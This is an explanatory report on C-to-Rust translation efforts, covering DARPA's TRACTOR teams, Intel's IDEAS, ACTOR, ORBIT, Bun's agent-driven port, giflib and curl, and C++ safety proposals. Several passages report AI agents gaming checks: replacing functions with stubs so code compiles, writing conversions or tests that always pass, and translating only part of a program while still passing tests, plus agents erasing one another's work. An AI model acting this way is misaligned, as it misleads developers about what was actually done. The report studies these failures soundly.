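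A tool called c2rust converts C into Rust by fixed rules. It expands this C program to more than 30 lines of Rust, most of which recreate the conditions of a C program. They copy the arguments into C's text format, build a list of pointers to the copies, and pass the list to an unsafe function that calls C's own printing function. The Rust compiler accepts the result but doesn't check how it uses the pointers, so the program can still crash if the name is missing. Wallach's handwritten Rust version has only two statements, which take the first argument, or an empty text if there is none, and print it with Rust's own function. This version can't misuse memory, but without a name it behaves differently from the original, printing only "Hello" and a comma.

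c2rust's output is just as unsafe on larger programs. *ORBIT* (Farrukh, Palit and colleagues, 2026) tested c2rust on 24 C programs, most over 1,000 lines long. The tool produced code that compiled for 15 of them, and on average 69.6 percent of the lines were unsafe.

Fixed rules can't do much better, because C code often lacks information that Rust's compiler requires. In C, a parameter declared as `char *name` may point to a single character, a string or an array of bytes. The function may read the data, change it, free it or keep the pointer for later. Programmers have to know which, but may have recorded it only in a comment, or nowhere. Rust uses different types for these cases: `&str` for text the function borrows, `String` for text it takes ownership of, and `&mut [u8]` for bytes it may change. If the function keeps a reference, the translator also has to work out how long the data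 will exist, which can depend on code in several other files.

Void pointers, which can point to data of any type, are harder still. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026), a post about Intel's translator, gives the example of a list whose header contains a field declared as `void *hash_table`. Only a search function elsewhere shows what the field points to, by converting the pointer to a particular type before using it. If a translator picks the wrong type early, it may later have to redo every function that uses the list.

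### How Intel's translator works

In Intel's tool, IDEAS, a language model writes the Rust, and ordinary software controls everything else. The software first lists the project's symbols (its functions, data structures and global variables), then sorts them so that each comes after the ones it depends on. When symbols depend on each other in a circle, the model translates them together.

For each symbol, IDEAS builds a prompt by fixed rules. The prompt contains the symbol's C code, the finished Rust versions of closely related functions, and only the signatures of more distant ones. (A signature lists a function's inputs and output, and in Rust it contains everything the compiler needs to check a call for memory safety.) The prompt also includes C code that uses the symbol. Often not all of this code fits, so IDEAS ranks it by difficulty and puts code that involves void pointers first. In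 the list example, this brought the search function into the prompt, and OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol then chose the right type in all ten attempts.

Every translated file begins with the instruction `#![forbid(unsafe_code)]`, which makes the compiler reject any unsafe code in it. If the file does not compile, IDEAS prompts the model again, up to a set number of times.

The rest of the program is still in C at this point and can't call a function that takes Rust types, so IDEAS has the model write a wrapper, a small function that accepts C types, converts them and calls the Rust code. Wrappers usually need unsafe code because they handle C pointers. A separate program generates each wrapper's signature. The remaining C code relies on that signature, so IDEAS rejects the model's answer if it changes even one byte of it.

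IDEAS then replaces the old C function with the wrapper, builds the mixed program and runs any available tests. If a test fails, it discards the translation and translates that symbol again from scratch. After the last symbol, it removes the wrappers, which leaves entirely safe Rust that C programs can no longer call.

Data structures get an extra check, because a mistake in one may go unnoticed until hundreds of functions depend on it. The model writes code to convert the structure from C to Rust and back, and a test that the data are unchanged afterward. Arvinte and Cornelius warn that a model can defeat this check by writing a conversion that does nothing useful or a test that always passes.

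Intel ran IDEAS on 80 C projects of 150 to 3,000 lines that Lincoln Laboratory had chosen for their difficult uses of memory. A project counted as a success only if it passed all its tests.

| Model | Successes without test feedback | Successes with test feedback | Individual tests passed with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 of 80 | 75 of 80 | 99.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 92.1% |

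Intel does not mention using separate tests for the final score, so the results with feedback may somewhat overstate the tool's performance. This problem doesn't affect Claude's 73 successes without feedback.

### The libgit2 trial

Intel also tried IDEAS on a much larger program, the command-line example that comes with libgit2, a C library for the version-control system Git. The program has about 112,000 lines of C and 4,600 symbols, including 133 interdependent symbols that the model had to translate together. Intel withheld the existing tests to learn how hard the translation would be for a developer to repair.

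Claude Opus 4.6 produced about 116,000 lines of Rust that compiled and contained no unsafe code. The translation cost roughly $2,500, an average of 55 cents per symbol or about two cents per line. But the program did not behave like the original. `git help` worked, but `git blame`, which shows who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately.

Repairing it with a coding assistant took eight hours of a developer's time and about $6.50. One fault, fixed with a single line, was that the program compared two memory addresses instead of the data stored there. Other functions were missing or were only stubs, placeholders that compile but do no work. The model had left them that way because its only feedback came from the compiler, which accepts stubs.

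After the repairs, libgit2's benchmark script ran without crashing, and `git blame` produced output identical to the C version's on Git's source code. That is impressive for a day's work, but these checks cover only one script and one command. Other commands may still contain stubs or wrong comparisons, and a developer would have to test them all to find out.

### Results from the six teams

*TRACTOR Benchmark for Evaluating C to Rust Translators* (Okhravi, Ogden and colleagues, 2026) describes the tests, which Lincoln Laboratory publishes in stages. The first set avoids most of what makes C hard to translate. For example, its programs never allocate memory on the heap. The second adds heap allocation, void pointers, and data that several parts of a program can change. There are also three larger projects: a small graphics library, a digital signature library called SPHINCS+, and a modified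 libgit2 of around 100,000 lines.

On the first set of programs, the six teams' translators passed 82.2 percent on average, according to Farrukh and colleagues. The best passed 98.7 percent and the worst 48.0 percent. In early 2026, Wallach thought it was too soon to call any team a winner or a loser.

The later libgit2 test showed clearer differences between the teams. *Agentic C to Rust translation* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) reports that DARPA judged five of the six translations to be nowhere near correct. The exception came from ACTOR, the translator built by Schesch and Ernst's own team at the University of Washington. ACTOR also received the highest score for idiomatic code, 4.2 out of 5, against 3.6 for the runner-up. Intel's tool was presumably among the other five.

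Unlike IDEAS, ACTOR gives a coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run programs) the whole C project and a prompt of at most 536 words, then lets the agent decide how to proceed. A second prompt tells the agent to test the Rust against the C version and fix any differences. This step mattered most for SPHINCS+, which developers can build in 128 configurations. ACTOR got 36 of them right without the step and all 128 with it.

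Schesch and Ernst ran ACTOR with three coding agents and compared it with other translators on 338 test cases. Each of the 128 configurations of SPHINCS+ counts as a case, which distorts the total, so the table lists them separately.

| Translator | SPHINCS+ (of 128) | All other cases (of 210) | Unsafe share of the Rust code |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACTOR with Kiro | 128 | 197 | 50% |
| ACTOR with Claude Code | 116 | 203 | 53% |
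| ACTOR with Codex | 44 | 200 | 39% |
| c2rust | 0 | 204 | 70% |
| GPT-5.4, a single request | 0 | 154 | 10% |

Outside SPHINCS+, the mechanical translator c2rust did slightly better than ACTOR. Reproducing the behavior of a small C program is therefore relatively easy if the Rust code can be unsafe. About half of ACTOR's own output is also unsafe, mainly because most of these tests require a library that C programs can still call. On the CRUST-Bench benchmark, which doesn't have that requirement, about 1 percent of ACTOR's code was unsafe.

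The amount of unsafe code can mislead in other ways. Okhravi and colleagues found a translation that contained a safe function and an unsafe wrapper, as intended, but the wrapper did all the work itself and never called the safe function. Some translations also switched off automatic style warnings for an entire project, so Lincoln Laboratory has people read the code as well. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compared translations of the GNU coreutils and found that newer techniques removed some unsafe code but often added other problems, such as new ways to crash. None consistently matched human translations.

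Two other teams rely more on mathematical analysis. Galois's *CRISP & CLEAR* describes a translator that rewrites the code in small steps, using both language models and rule-based tools, and analyzes the program to limit what the models may change. A second tool compares runs of the old and new programs, using a formal definition of what compiled code means. Immunant, the company behind c2rust, is one of Galois's partners. The Wisconsin group, which has a $5 million award, wants its tools to certify that each translation is correct. Alvin Cheung, a member of the group, said in Barrett-Wilt's *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future* that the method had worked in several other fields but that extending it to C and Rust was still an unsolved problem.

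ORBIT, a research system by Farrukh and colleagues, falls between IDEAS and ACTOR. It uses coding agents but gives them one function at a time and checks their work with ordinary software. The researchers had noticed that some models, when asked to fill in a function, replaced the marker for unfinished code with a "to do" comment. ORBIT's translations of the 24 programs all compiled, 22 passed their tests, and only about 0.1 percent of the lines were unsafe. When the researchers gave an agent one of these programs without this structure, its translation also compiled and passed its tests, but the agent had translated only 64 percent of the functions and 3 percent of the original test cases.

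### What counts as a correct translation

Wallach thinks it is even harder to produce evidence that the old and new programs are equivalent than to translate the code. TRACTOR eventually has to persuade a team to abandon working C code. That code is often the only specification, which makes its bugs part of the specification.

Lincoln Laboratory counts a translation as correct if it gives the same output on every test as the C program built with one particular compiler. Okhravi and colleagues summarize this rule as "C means what LLVM does". In principle it applies even to output that results from undefined behavior, but the automatic scoring skips any test that the evaluators have flagged for such behavior.

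The rule is hard to apply consistently, because the translation is meant to remove memory bugs. A faithful translation of Wallach's password program would still let in anyone who typed nine letters. Okhravi and colleagues don't claim to know the best way to handle such cases, but they think the most dangerous option is to change a program's behavior without involving its developer. That seems right. A tool could at least list the places where it changed the program's behavior and let the developer decide.

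The same problem arises where the C code is well defined. Some of ACTOR's failures came from C programs that cut off long input without warning, while the Rust versions read all of it. Schesch and Ernst think the Rust behavior is arguably better, but it failed the tests. The stricter view has some merit, because other software can depend on such quirks, as Ubuntu found with its new command-line tools. Farrukh and colleagues traced other failures to small differences between standard functions. For example, C's `fputs` stops writing at the first zero byte, but the Rust function the model used writes everything.

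Tests aren't fully reliable either. CRUST-Bench adapted C tests to Rust by hand, and Schesch and Ernst found errors in 13 of the 100 sets. In another 21 projects, the tests expected results that nobody could have derived from the C code. In one of them, the C program ended each entry with a line break, but the Rust test expected text without it.

*Re-Testing LLM-Based C-to-Rust Translations Against Their Original C* (Hassnain, 2026) provides the best evidence on how well developers check their translators. Hassnain surveyed 34 systems that use language models and retested the 11 whose developers had released both the C and the Rust code in runnable form. Hassnain ran both versions on the same inputs and compared all their output, ignoring differences caused only by undefined behavior in the C.

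All 11 systems had released faulty translations. Hassnain found 160 defects, of which 93 gave wrong output or crashed on ordinary inputs. The systems' own checks had accepted 86 of the faulty translations, and in 81 of those cases the check had never compared the C and Rust programs on an input that would have revealed the fault.

A system called VERT recorded 90 translations as having passed a model checker, a tool that tries to establish that a property holds for every input within set limits. Because of a mistake in the setup, the model checker never reached the comparison in any of them. In one, the C function computes n(2n − 1), which is 15 when n is 3, but the Rust version computes n² and returns 9. Another system's version of `tail`, a command that prints the end of a file, printed the last three lines when asked for the last three bytes.

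ACTOR's translations had faults too. Hassnain tested 149 of them and found defects in 36, including 26 that had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. Fourteen of those 26 differed from the original C only in how they read numbers. For instance, Rust's standard function rejects a number with a leading space, while C's accepts it.

Hassnain's retest found defects in only a minority of the translations, 48 of the 305 VERT functions and 6 of 286 files from another system. That system's own check had rejected all six. The true number of defective translations is probably higher, because the retest caught between 20 and 91 percent of the bugs Hassnain planted to measure it, depending on the system. Only one system's developers, out of 34, reported testing their check on translations they knew to be wrong.

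Where tests are missing, language models can write them. Intel gave Claude Mythos Preview 68 of Lincoln Laboratory's C libraries and asked for tests that would exercise every branch, meaning every path the code can take at a decision point. The tests covered 88 percent of the branches on average, at a median cost of about $4 per library, and were as useful to IDEAS as tests written by experts. But none of the libraries had more than 3,500 lines. A test can also cover a branch with a single input, and the translation may still be wrong for other inputs. For example, the C function that VERT mistranslated has no branches, so a test with n = 1 covers it completely but misses the error, because both versions return 1.

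A proof that a translation is correct could cover every input, but it requires precise mathematical models of both languages, which the Wisconsin group is still developing. Sanjit Seshia, one of the group's leaders, expects such a proof to require a modular approach, with verification built into the process that writes the code.

### Whether better models make the program unnecessary

Wallach raised this question in the keynote. Google's Gemini had translated the password program from a one-sentence request, removing the buffer overflow and handling a missing password sensibly. Models have improved quickly on harder tasks too. In the first *CRUST-Bench* results, from 2025, OpenAI's o1 did best, solving 15 percent of the tasks in one try and 37 percent with feedback from the compiler and tests. Schesch and Ernst report that ACTOR, with test feedback, solved 82 of the 87 tasks that remained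 after they excluded projects with faulty tests.

Better models have already made some elaborate translators look unnecessary. SmartC2Rust, a research system with 38,000 lines of supporting code, passed 40 of the 338 cases, partly because it can't handle libraries without extra manual work. ACTOR passed up to 325 with a few hundred words of instructions. But when Schesch and Ernst cut those instructions to a minimum, ACTOR's score with Claude Code fell from 319 to 171. Removing only the advice on building several configurations lowered the score by 115, and removing only the instruction to keep compiling and fixing errors lowered it by 70. Future models may need fewer of these instructions.

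Wallach wants to continue because a team won't give up its old code without evidence, and a better translator doesn't produce that evidence by itself. This is a good argument for the testing half of the program but a weaker one for developing six separate translators, since Lincoln Laboratory's benchmarks and the teams' equivalence tools will be useful whichever model writes the Rust.

Arvinte and Cornelius point out that firmware will need some unsafe Rust however good the translators become. For other code, Wallach would start with parsers, which turn incoming files and messages into data a program can use. Wallach suggests that handwritten parsers are arguably the source of 80 percent of the published vulnerabilities in C and C++ code. Translated parsers should also be easier to check than most code, because a team can run millions of files through the old and new versions and compare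 the results.

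## Whole rewrites by AI agents: Bun, giflib and curl

In 2026, developers used AI agents to rewrite three widely used programs in Rust, whereas DARPA's six teams mostly test their translators on benchmark programs. The team behind Bun, which runs JavaScript programs outside a web browser, rewrote Bun and released the result. Google produced a replacement for giflib, a C library that handles GIF images. Outsiders made two Rust versions of curl, a tool and library for transferring data over the internet, but curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, is staying with C.

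### Why Bun's team left Zig

The AI company Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025. Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, works there and did much of the port with a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. Anthropic therefore had a commercial interest in the port's success, and most of the details come from Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026).

Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and a smaller amount of C++. Zig is newer than C but also leaves memory management to the programmer. A Zig programmer usually writes a cleanup instruction wherever the program obtains memory. Forgetting the instruction causes a leak, in which memory use keeps growing, and running it twice frees the same memory twice.

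Managing memory was harder in Bun than in most Zig programs because the JavaScript it runs is garbage-collected and its own Zig code was not. In one bug, Bun recorded the location of data that a program was sending over the network, then called a conversion function from that program. The function could release the data before Bun sent it, causing a use after free. Sumner lists 13 bugs that a single release fixed, nearly all memory errors or leaks, and calls them a small sample.

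The team already ran its tests with a tool that detects memory errors. It had also planned stricter coding rules for Zig, but reviewers would have had to enforce them. Rust's compiler rejects most such mistakes and inserts the cleanup code itself. Sumner estimates that porting by hand would have taken three engineers about a year, with no fixes or new features in the meantime, and says the team would never have done it.

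### Eleven days with 64 agents

Sumner wanted the Rust code to closely resemble the Zig code so that the team could still maintain it. He and Claude spent about three hours working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which produced a porting guide. Agents then went through every field of every data structure to determine how long its data had to last, which Zig code, like C code, doesn't record. After a trial on three files, about 64 instances of Claude translated all 1,448 files in parallel.

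The first attempt went wrong within two minutes because the instances shared one copy of the code, and some ran version-control commands that set aside or erased the others' unfinished work. Sumner banned those commands. When the instances had translated everything, none of it worked, and the compiler eventually reported about 16,000 errors. Some instances got rid of errors by replacing functions with stubs, as the model in Intel's libgit2 trial had done. Sumner told the reviewing instances to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment to justify it, and the stubs stopped appearing within a few hours.

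Bun's tests made the port feasible. They are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript that Bun can run, so the same tests worked on both the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux, the suite has about 60,000 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. At first, 972 test files failed on the team's test servers, and two days later 23 did. Sumner merged the port into Bun's official code on 14 May, 11 days after starting, once the tests passed on all six platforms. He says the agents did not skip or delete any tests.

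The model usage up to the merge cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig, excluding Sumner's own time and all later work. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, other teams should be able to do the same if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite and money for the model. Many old C programs lack such a test suite. The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, quoted in Willison (2026), concluded more broadly that programming languages used to lock projects in but increasingly don't. He thought this made Rust as expendable as Zig.

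### Reviewing a million lines

The port added 1,009,272 lines, far too many for Sumner to read in full. For each piece of work, one instance of Claude wrote the code, at least two others looked for faults, and another made the corrections. The reviewing instances saw only the change, not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner separated the roles because an instance tends to favor accepting code it has written.

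One of the bugs this caught involved a pipe, a channel for passing data between programs. The new code called a C library to close the pipe, which the library does a moment later. But Rust's automatic cleanup freed the pipe's memory as soon as the block of code ended, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it again. Rust's compiler didn't flag the bug because it can't check what a C library does with a pointer.

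Sumner read a lot of the code side by side with the original and checked whether the reviewing instances were catching discrepancies. When he found a recurring mistake, he changed the agents' instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN*, an analysis of the project's history, used the time zone stored with each commit (a recorded change) to attribute 6,667 commits to the automated system and 88 to Sumner. Using the same model to write and review the code is a weakness, because the reviewing instances may overlook the same kinds of mistakes that the writing instances do.

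Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, called the Rust port "unreviewed slop". In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asked why anyone should trust the test suite to check a million new lines when it had failed to catch the bugs in the Zig code. This is a good question, but the tests were meant to show that the new program behaved like the old one, while Rust's compiler was supposed to prevent the memory errors. The method is weak in code the tests don't cover and in unsafe code.

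By July, Sumner knew of 19 things that the port had broken, all of which the team had fixed. Most of these bugs came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, one assertion (a check that something is true) in Bun's Zig code also added a file to a list that Bun needed for updating web pages during development. Zig runs the expression inside an assertion like this in every version of the program. The agents translated it with a Rust assertion that the compiler removes from release versions, including the expression inside. As a result, the feature worked in the developers' test builds but failed in some cases for users.

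AkitaOnRails' *The Bun in Rust Response Andrew Kelly Should Have Written* (2026) defended the port as careful engineering, pointing to the guide, the trial run, the hostile reviews and the repeated corrections to the process. This is a fair answer to the charge of carelessness, but it doesn't show how many faults remain.

### What 13,000 unsafe blocks mean

Around the time of the merge, Node.js Tech Stack's *Bun v1.3.14 Released* reported 13,044 unsafe blocks in about 960,000 lines of Rust. Bun's AI-generated *Rust codebase audit* (2026) counted 13,365 a week after the merge. It estimated that the team could turn about 9,300 of them into safe code and would have to keep about 4,000, many for calls into C and C++. In July Sumner still counted about 13,000, covering about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or 3.5 percent. Bun's team does not appear to have published a newer count.

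That percentage is slightly below Android's, which is about 4 percent. But Android's reviewers examine such blocks with particular care, while most of Bun's came from a mechanical translation that agents reviewed. Still, 78 percent of Bun's blocks are a single line, which makes them easier to check.

The count also misses a more serious problem, which is that some functions the port marked as safe were not. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026) describes one that was found within two days of the merge. The function stored a reference to some text but discarded the information about how long the text would last, so safe code could keep using the text after the program had freed it. Rust's borrow checker is meant to prevent this. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which adds to the number of unsafe operations but labels the function correctly. A commenter on Hacker News thought such mislabeling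 was not unreasonable in the first stage of a port from an unsafe language, as long as the team corrected it later.

Bun can't yet claim to be memory-safe, because it has so much unsafe code still to check and includes a large JavaScript engine in C++. But the compiler now checks most of the code, memory cleanup is largely automatic, and the team has a list of places to inspect. By July the team had completed 11 rounds of AI security review, and fuzzing had run Bun's parsers 100 billion times, leading to around 15 fixes. Piirainen therefore goes too far in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good* by concluding from the unsafe blocks that the port had failed to deliver the safety that was its stated purpose.

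Array checks help too. In one of the 19 regressions, an old indexing mistake from the Zig code would have made the program write past the end of an array, but Rust stopped it first. Sumner acknowledges that Zig can make the same check, but the team had switched it off on macOS and Linux.

### What users noticed

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, runs on Bun and switched to the Rust version on 17 June. Sumner reports that startup became 10 percent faster on Linux and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison confirmed the switch by finding the names of 563 Rust source files inside an installed copy of Claude Code.

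The best outside evidence comes from Prisma (2026), a company that hosts other people's programs on Bun. In one test, a program repeatedly read the same stored file without keeping any of the data. With the last Zig version, memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 reads and kept growing until the system killed the program. With an early Rust version, memory use peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 reads. Prisma also found that database connections recovered with the Rust version after it paused and resumed a machine, whereas they got stuck with the Zig versions it had used. It launched its service on the unfinished Rust version for these reasons, though it thought the unsafe code still needed auditing.

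Prisma compared two versions of Bun, which differed in more than their language. Kelley argues that bugs disappear when a team spends time on them, in any language, and that Bun's team had not done so. He points to TigerBeetle, a database in Zig whose developers put in that time. He also says that Zig has long supported the optimization that Sumner credits for Bun's higher speed, and that the work to make Bun's program file smaller had nothing to do with Rust. Sumner partly bears this out by blaming the Zig version's size on the team's overuse of one of Zig's features. (Kelley is hardly neutral, since the post also describes a bitter falling-out with Sumner.)

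One memory leak is better evidence for Rust. The Zig version of Bun leaked about 3 MB each time a program used it to bundle source files. After 2,000 runs, the Zig version used 6,745 MB and the Rust version 609 MB. The team had attempted a fix in Zig but never adopted it, because without automatic cleanup it was hard to be confident that the fix was right. But Claude did $165,000 worth of work on the Rust version and no comparable work on the Zig code, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of the effort.

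The stable release, Bun 1.4, took much longer than the port. Bun (2026) announced it on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge and six weeks after the date Sumner first gave. Piirainen, a longtime user, complained of repeated broken promises and noted that more than 5,000 proposed code changes were awaiting a decision. The release also included many new features and fixes for over 2,900 issues, so the port wasn't the only possible cause of the delay. By 10 October the team was on version 1.4.3, which fixed 166 more issues (Sumner, 2026, *Bun v1.4.3*).

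### giflib and differential fuzzing

Google chose a much smaller target, giflib. According to the GIFLIB project, which maintains the library, it has been extracting images from GIF files since 1989 and is in web browsers, game consoles and smartphones. The project describes the code as very mature, needing only occasional, very minor fixes. In March, however, Moroney's *CVE-2026-26740 giflib* (2026) recorded a buffer overflow that could crash programs using the library.

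Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes how its security team used AI to rewrite giflib in Rust. Existing programs had to be able to use the replacement without changes. A Rust library can allow this by offering the same functions, with the same names and data layout, through C's binary interface. Only the outermost layer then needs unsafe code, and the code that interprets the image file can be safe.

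Google checked the result with differential fuzzing, which gives the same random or slightly damaged files to the old and new programs and compares what they return. For an image library, that would include the picture's size, its pixels and any error, whereas ordinary fuzzing mainly looks for crashes. The fuzzer usually keeps files that reach new parts of the code and alters them further, so it explores cases that no test author thought of.

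Differential fuzzing needs no list of correct answers, because the old program supplies them. Bun's tests work only where someone has written down the expected result. Differential fuzzing also tries far more inputs than the checks in AI translators that Hassnain found inadequate. It suits image libraries particularly well, since the same file should always produce the same picture. Much of what Bun does depends on timing and on other computers, so two correct runs can give different results.

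A difference between the two programs' output doesn't show which one is wrong. Suppose a GIF declares a picture of 100 by 100 pixels but contains data for only half of it. The C library might return half a picture while the Rust version reports an error, and someone has to work out whether other software relies on the half picture. Testing also can't prove that the programs will agree on files that weren't tested.

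InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the Rust version kept the library's speed and that the project showed AI translations need continuing human oversight.

### Stenberg's case against a Rust curl

People have asked Daniel Stenberg for years, often as a joke, to rewrite curl in Rust. In 2026, two projects did so without him. The first, urlx, appeared a few months before the second, which came out in November and cost $8,600 according to its makers. According to *Actual curl rewrites in rust* (Stenberg, 2026), the second project's agents turned 185,000 lines of C into 340,000 lines of Rust in a little over three weeks.

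Stenberg was amused and puzzled, but not persuaded. He argued that writing code once was never the hard part of software. The agents could manage it because curl has thorough documentation, thousands of test cases and many programs that use it, and because AI companies had trained their models on its code for years. He sees curl's real value in the community that keeps improving it and in its decades-long record of keeping its interface stable. It will take time to see whether a newcomer can match that.

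The rewrites were also out of date when they appeared. While the agents worked, curl's developers merged over 300 changes that the Rust versions lacked, including just over 200 bug fixes and patches for a few vulnerabilities. Stenberg acknowledged that the rewriters could have agents translate curl's changes as they arrive, about 11 a day. That would probably be cheap, but the rewriters would still depend on Stenberg's team to find most of the bugs, and would have to find the bugs introduced by their own translation without that team's help.

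Bun's team had no rival version to keep up with because it replaced its own code and stopped developing the Zig version. Google has less to keep up with in giflib because the original rarely changes. An outside rewrite of a project that changes often has to keep up with the original, even if the rewrite cost little to produce.

Stenberg's other argument was about safety. He judged that a memory-safe language would most likely have prevented 14, or 17.3 percent, of the 81 vulnerabilities that the curl project had confirmed in 2026 by mid-November. He wrote that a Rust version of curl would still have had the other 67.

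A reader named Jesse replied that 17.3 percent sounded like a very good reason to rewrite curl, and that such counts leave out the features developers never attempt because an unsafe language makes them too risky. Stenberg disagreed, saying that developers can work without fear because of good architecture, tests and tools. He said C had never held back a feature in curl, and he thought curl had too many features, if anything.

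Curl's 17.3 percent is a poor guide to other projects. On Android the share was 76 percent in 2019. Curl's developers have had decades to remove such bugs from its older code, and a younger C program with weaker tests could have a far higher share. The figure also counts every vulnerability equally. Android's memory bugs were critical far more often than its other bugs, so the 14 in curl may also be more serious than the rest.

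For curl itself, however, Stenberg may even be overestimating what a rewrite would achieve. His estimate assumes that the Rust version would add no vulnerabilities of its own, but Ubuntu's Rust command-line tools, which also replaced mature C programs, added dozens.

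## Making C and C++ safer instead of leaving them

Stenberg relies on good architecture, tests and tools to keep curl safe in C. Other developers want to build more protection into the two languages, their libraries and the processors that run the programs. If that works well enough, projects can avoid most of the drawbacks of switching. Programmers can keep using their training and certified tools, old code needs no interface to a new language, and users avoid the new bugs that come with a rewrite. A better compiler or library also protects all the code rebuilt with it, including old code that nobody fully understands.

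Herb Sutter (2025), who chaired the C++ standards committee for many years, argued that the planned improvements, if successful, would reduce the number of vulnerabilities in C++ to the level of memory-safe languages and remove every safety-related reason not to use it. By that measure, C++ does not have to rule out all memory errors, as long as the remaining ones rarely help an attacker.

### Safe C++ or Profiles

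The ISO committee had two main proposals for making C++ itself safer. *Safe C++* (Baxter and Mazakas, 2024) proposed adding Rust's ownership rules and borrow checker to the language. The compiler would reject dangerous operations, such as pointer arithmetic, in any function the programmer marked as "safe". An out-of-bounds array index would stop the program at run time, as in Rust.

Their first example is a loop that goes through a list of numbers and appends every odd one to the same list. Rust's borrow checker catches this kind of mistake, and Baxter's experimental C++ compiler, Circle, also rejects the loop and points to the line that appends.

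Existing files would compile as before, because programmers would turn on the new rules file by file. But safe code would need a second standard library. When a C++ program moves data out of a "unique pointer", for example, the old pointer becomes null, and using it afterward is undefined behavior. Baxter and Mazakas replaced the unique pointer with a type that is never null, which required a new way of moving objects in the language.

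Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, favors Profiles. *Profiles are coming* (Davidson, 2026) describes a profile as a set of rules that programmers can switch on in their source code to get a particular guarantee. A profile for array bounds might forbid pointer arithmetic throughout a file but let the programmer suppress the rule for one line that has to be fast. *C++ Profiles* (Dos Reis, 2025) describes a general framework that would work with any set of rules, whether for memory safety or for teaching a modern style.

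Stroustrup calls the method "subset of superset". The language first gains a safe tool, such as a list that checks its indexes, and a profile then bans the raw feature that the tool replaces. Earlier attempts that only banned features failed because programmers needed pointer arithmetic to build the checked lists.

The committee's safety group preferred Profiles. Briefly's *Safe C++ proposal for memory safety flames out*, which summarizes an InfoWorld report, reports a poll result of 19 for Profiles, nine for Safe C++, 11 for both and six neutral. Counting those who chose both, 30 of the 45 wanted work on Profiles and 20 wanted work on Safe C++, which is a lot of support for a proposal the group then dropped. The reasons given were that Profiles were compatible with old code and could be ready for C++26, the next version of the standard, while Safe C++ meant a fundamental redesign. Baxter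 later confirmed that the proposal would go no further, according to Techzine's *C++ opts for Profiles and leaves Safe C++ behind*.

The committee's general principles also counted against Safe C++. *SD-10* (2024), from EWG, the group that handles changes to the language, advises against two competing versions of a standard type and against labels that spread, such as a "safe" label that a function can carry only if every function it calls carries it too. It describes more than about one annotation per 1,000 lines as heavy, and says that systems needing more have never been widely adopted, except inside companies whose executives required them.

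Rust caught on even though it has a "safe" default and many lifetime annotations. But its programmers started without 40 years of existing code, so the worry about adding such annotations to C++ is reasonable. Safe C++ would have reduced the problem by allowing marked unsafe code inside safe functions. The principles are guidelines, so the committee could have made an exception.

### Stroustrup's appeal

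In February 2025, just before the C++ standards committee settled the features of C++26, Stroustrup sent its members a "call to urgent action". Someone leaked it, so he published it the next month as *Note to the C++ standards committee members* (Stroustrup, 2025). He described C++ as under attack from American and European regulators, company managers and advocates of other languages. He warned that if the committee did nothing, important new projects would avoid C++ and funding for its tools would fall.

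Stroustrup wrote that the US government demanded a plan for memory safety by 2026, which is an overstatement because CISA and the FBI had no power to enforce the deadline. His argument about its indirect effects is better. He thought that managers who had heard a language called dangerous would avoid it wherever they could, not only in the sensitive or network-facing code that some people expected the pressure to affect. He also considered the demands reasonable but too weak for the long term.

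Stroustrup wanted the framework and a few important profiles in C++26, with more to follow. He warned that otherwise each company would impose its own restrictions, and code would be hard to share between companies with different ones. The ISO committee, WG21, was not persuaded that Profiles were ready. It chose to develop them in a separate white paper, according to its February meeting report (WG21, 2025). Profiles therefore missed C++26, even though its schedule had been an argument for choosing them.

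### Why no profile matches Rust's guarantee

Critics object that no profile yet offers a guarantee as strong as Rust's. Stroustrup conceded in the same note that the first profiles would give weaker guarantees than he wanted. In *A principled approach to safety profiles*, Müller (2025) urged the committee to standardize only profiles that eliminate a whole class of undefined behavior, and to leave out style rules and checks that merely make errors less likely.

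The difficulty, which DARPA's translators also face, is that the old code does not contain enough information. Suppose a C++ function takes a list and a reference to a number, appends an item to the list, and then changes the number. This is harmless if the number is stored outside the list. If the number is an item in the list, appending may move the list, and the function then writes to freed memory. The function's code is the same in both cases. In Rust, the types of the two inputs rule out the second case, because a reference that can change the list must be the only reference to it or to anything in it.

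A C++ compiler that analyzes only this function can reject it, but the same rule would also reject a lot of correct code. It can require the programmer to declare that the two inputs never overlap, but the committee wants to limit that kind of annotation. Or it can accept the function and miss the bug. Run-time checks could catch the bug, but they would slow the program down. Profiles can still prevent simpler errors, such as the use of uninitialized variables, but I see no way to match Rust's guarantee without at least one of these drawbacks.

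### Where Profiles stand in late 2026

The committee has made more progress on organizing the work than on the rules. In *A proposed plan for profiles in C++*, Bindels (April 2026) counted four recent papers on Profiles, "so far none successful", and complained that the committee still had not agreed on a description of what profiles could do. The plan was to choose the design principles and two or three initial profiles by June, decide by November how to switch profiles on for part of a program, and merge the result into the draft of C++29 in early 2028.

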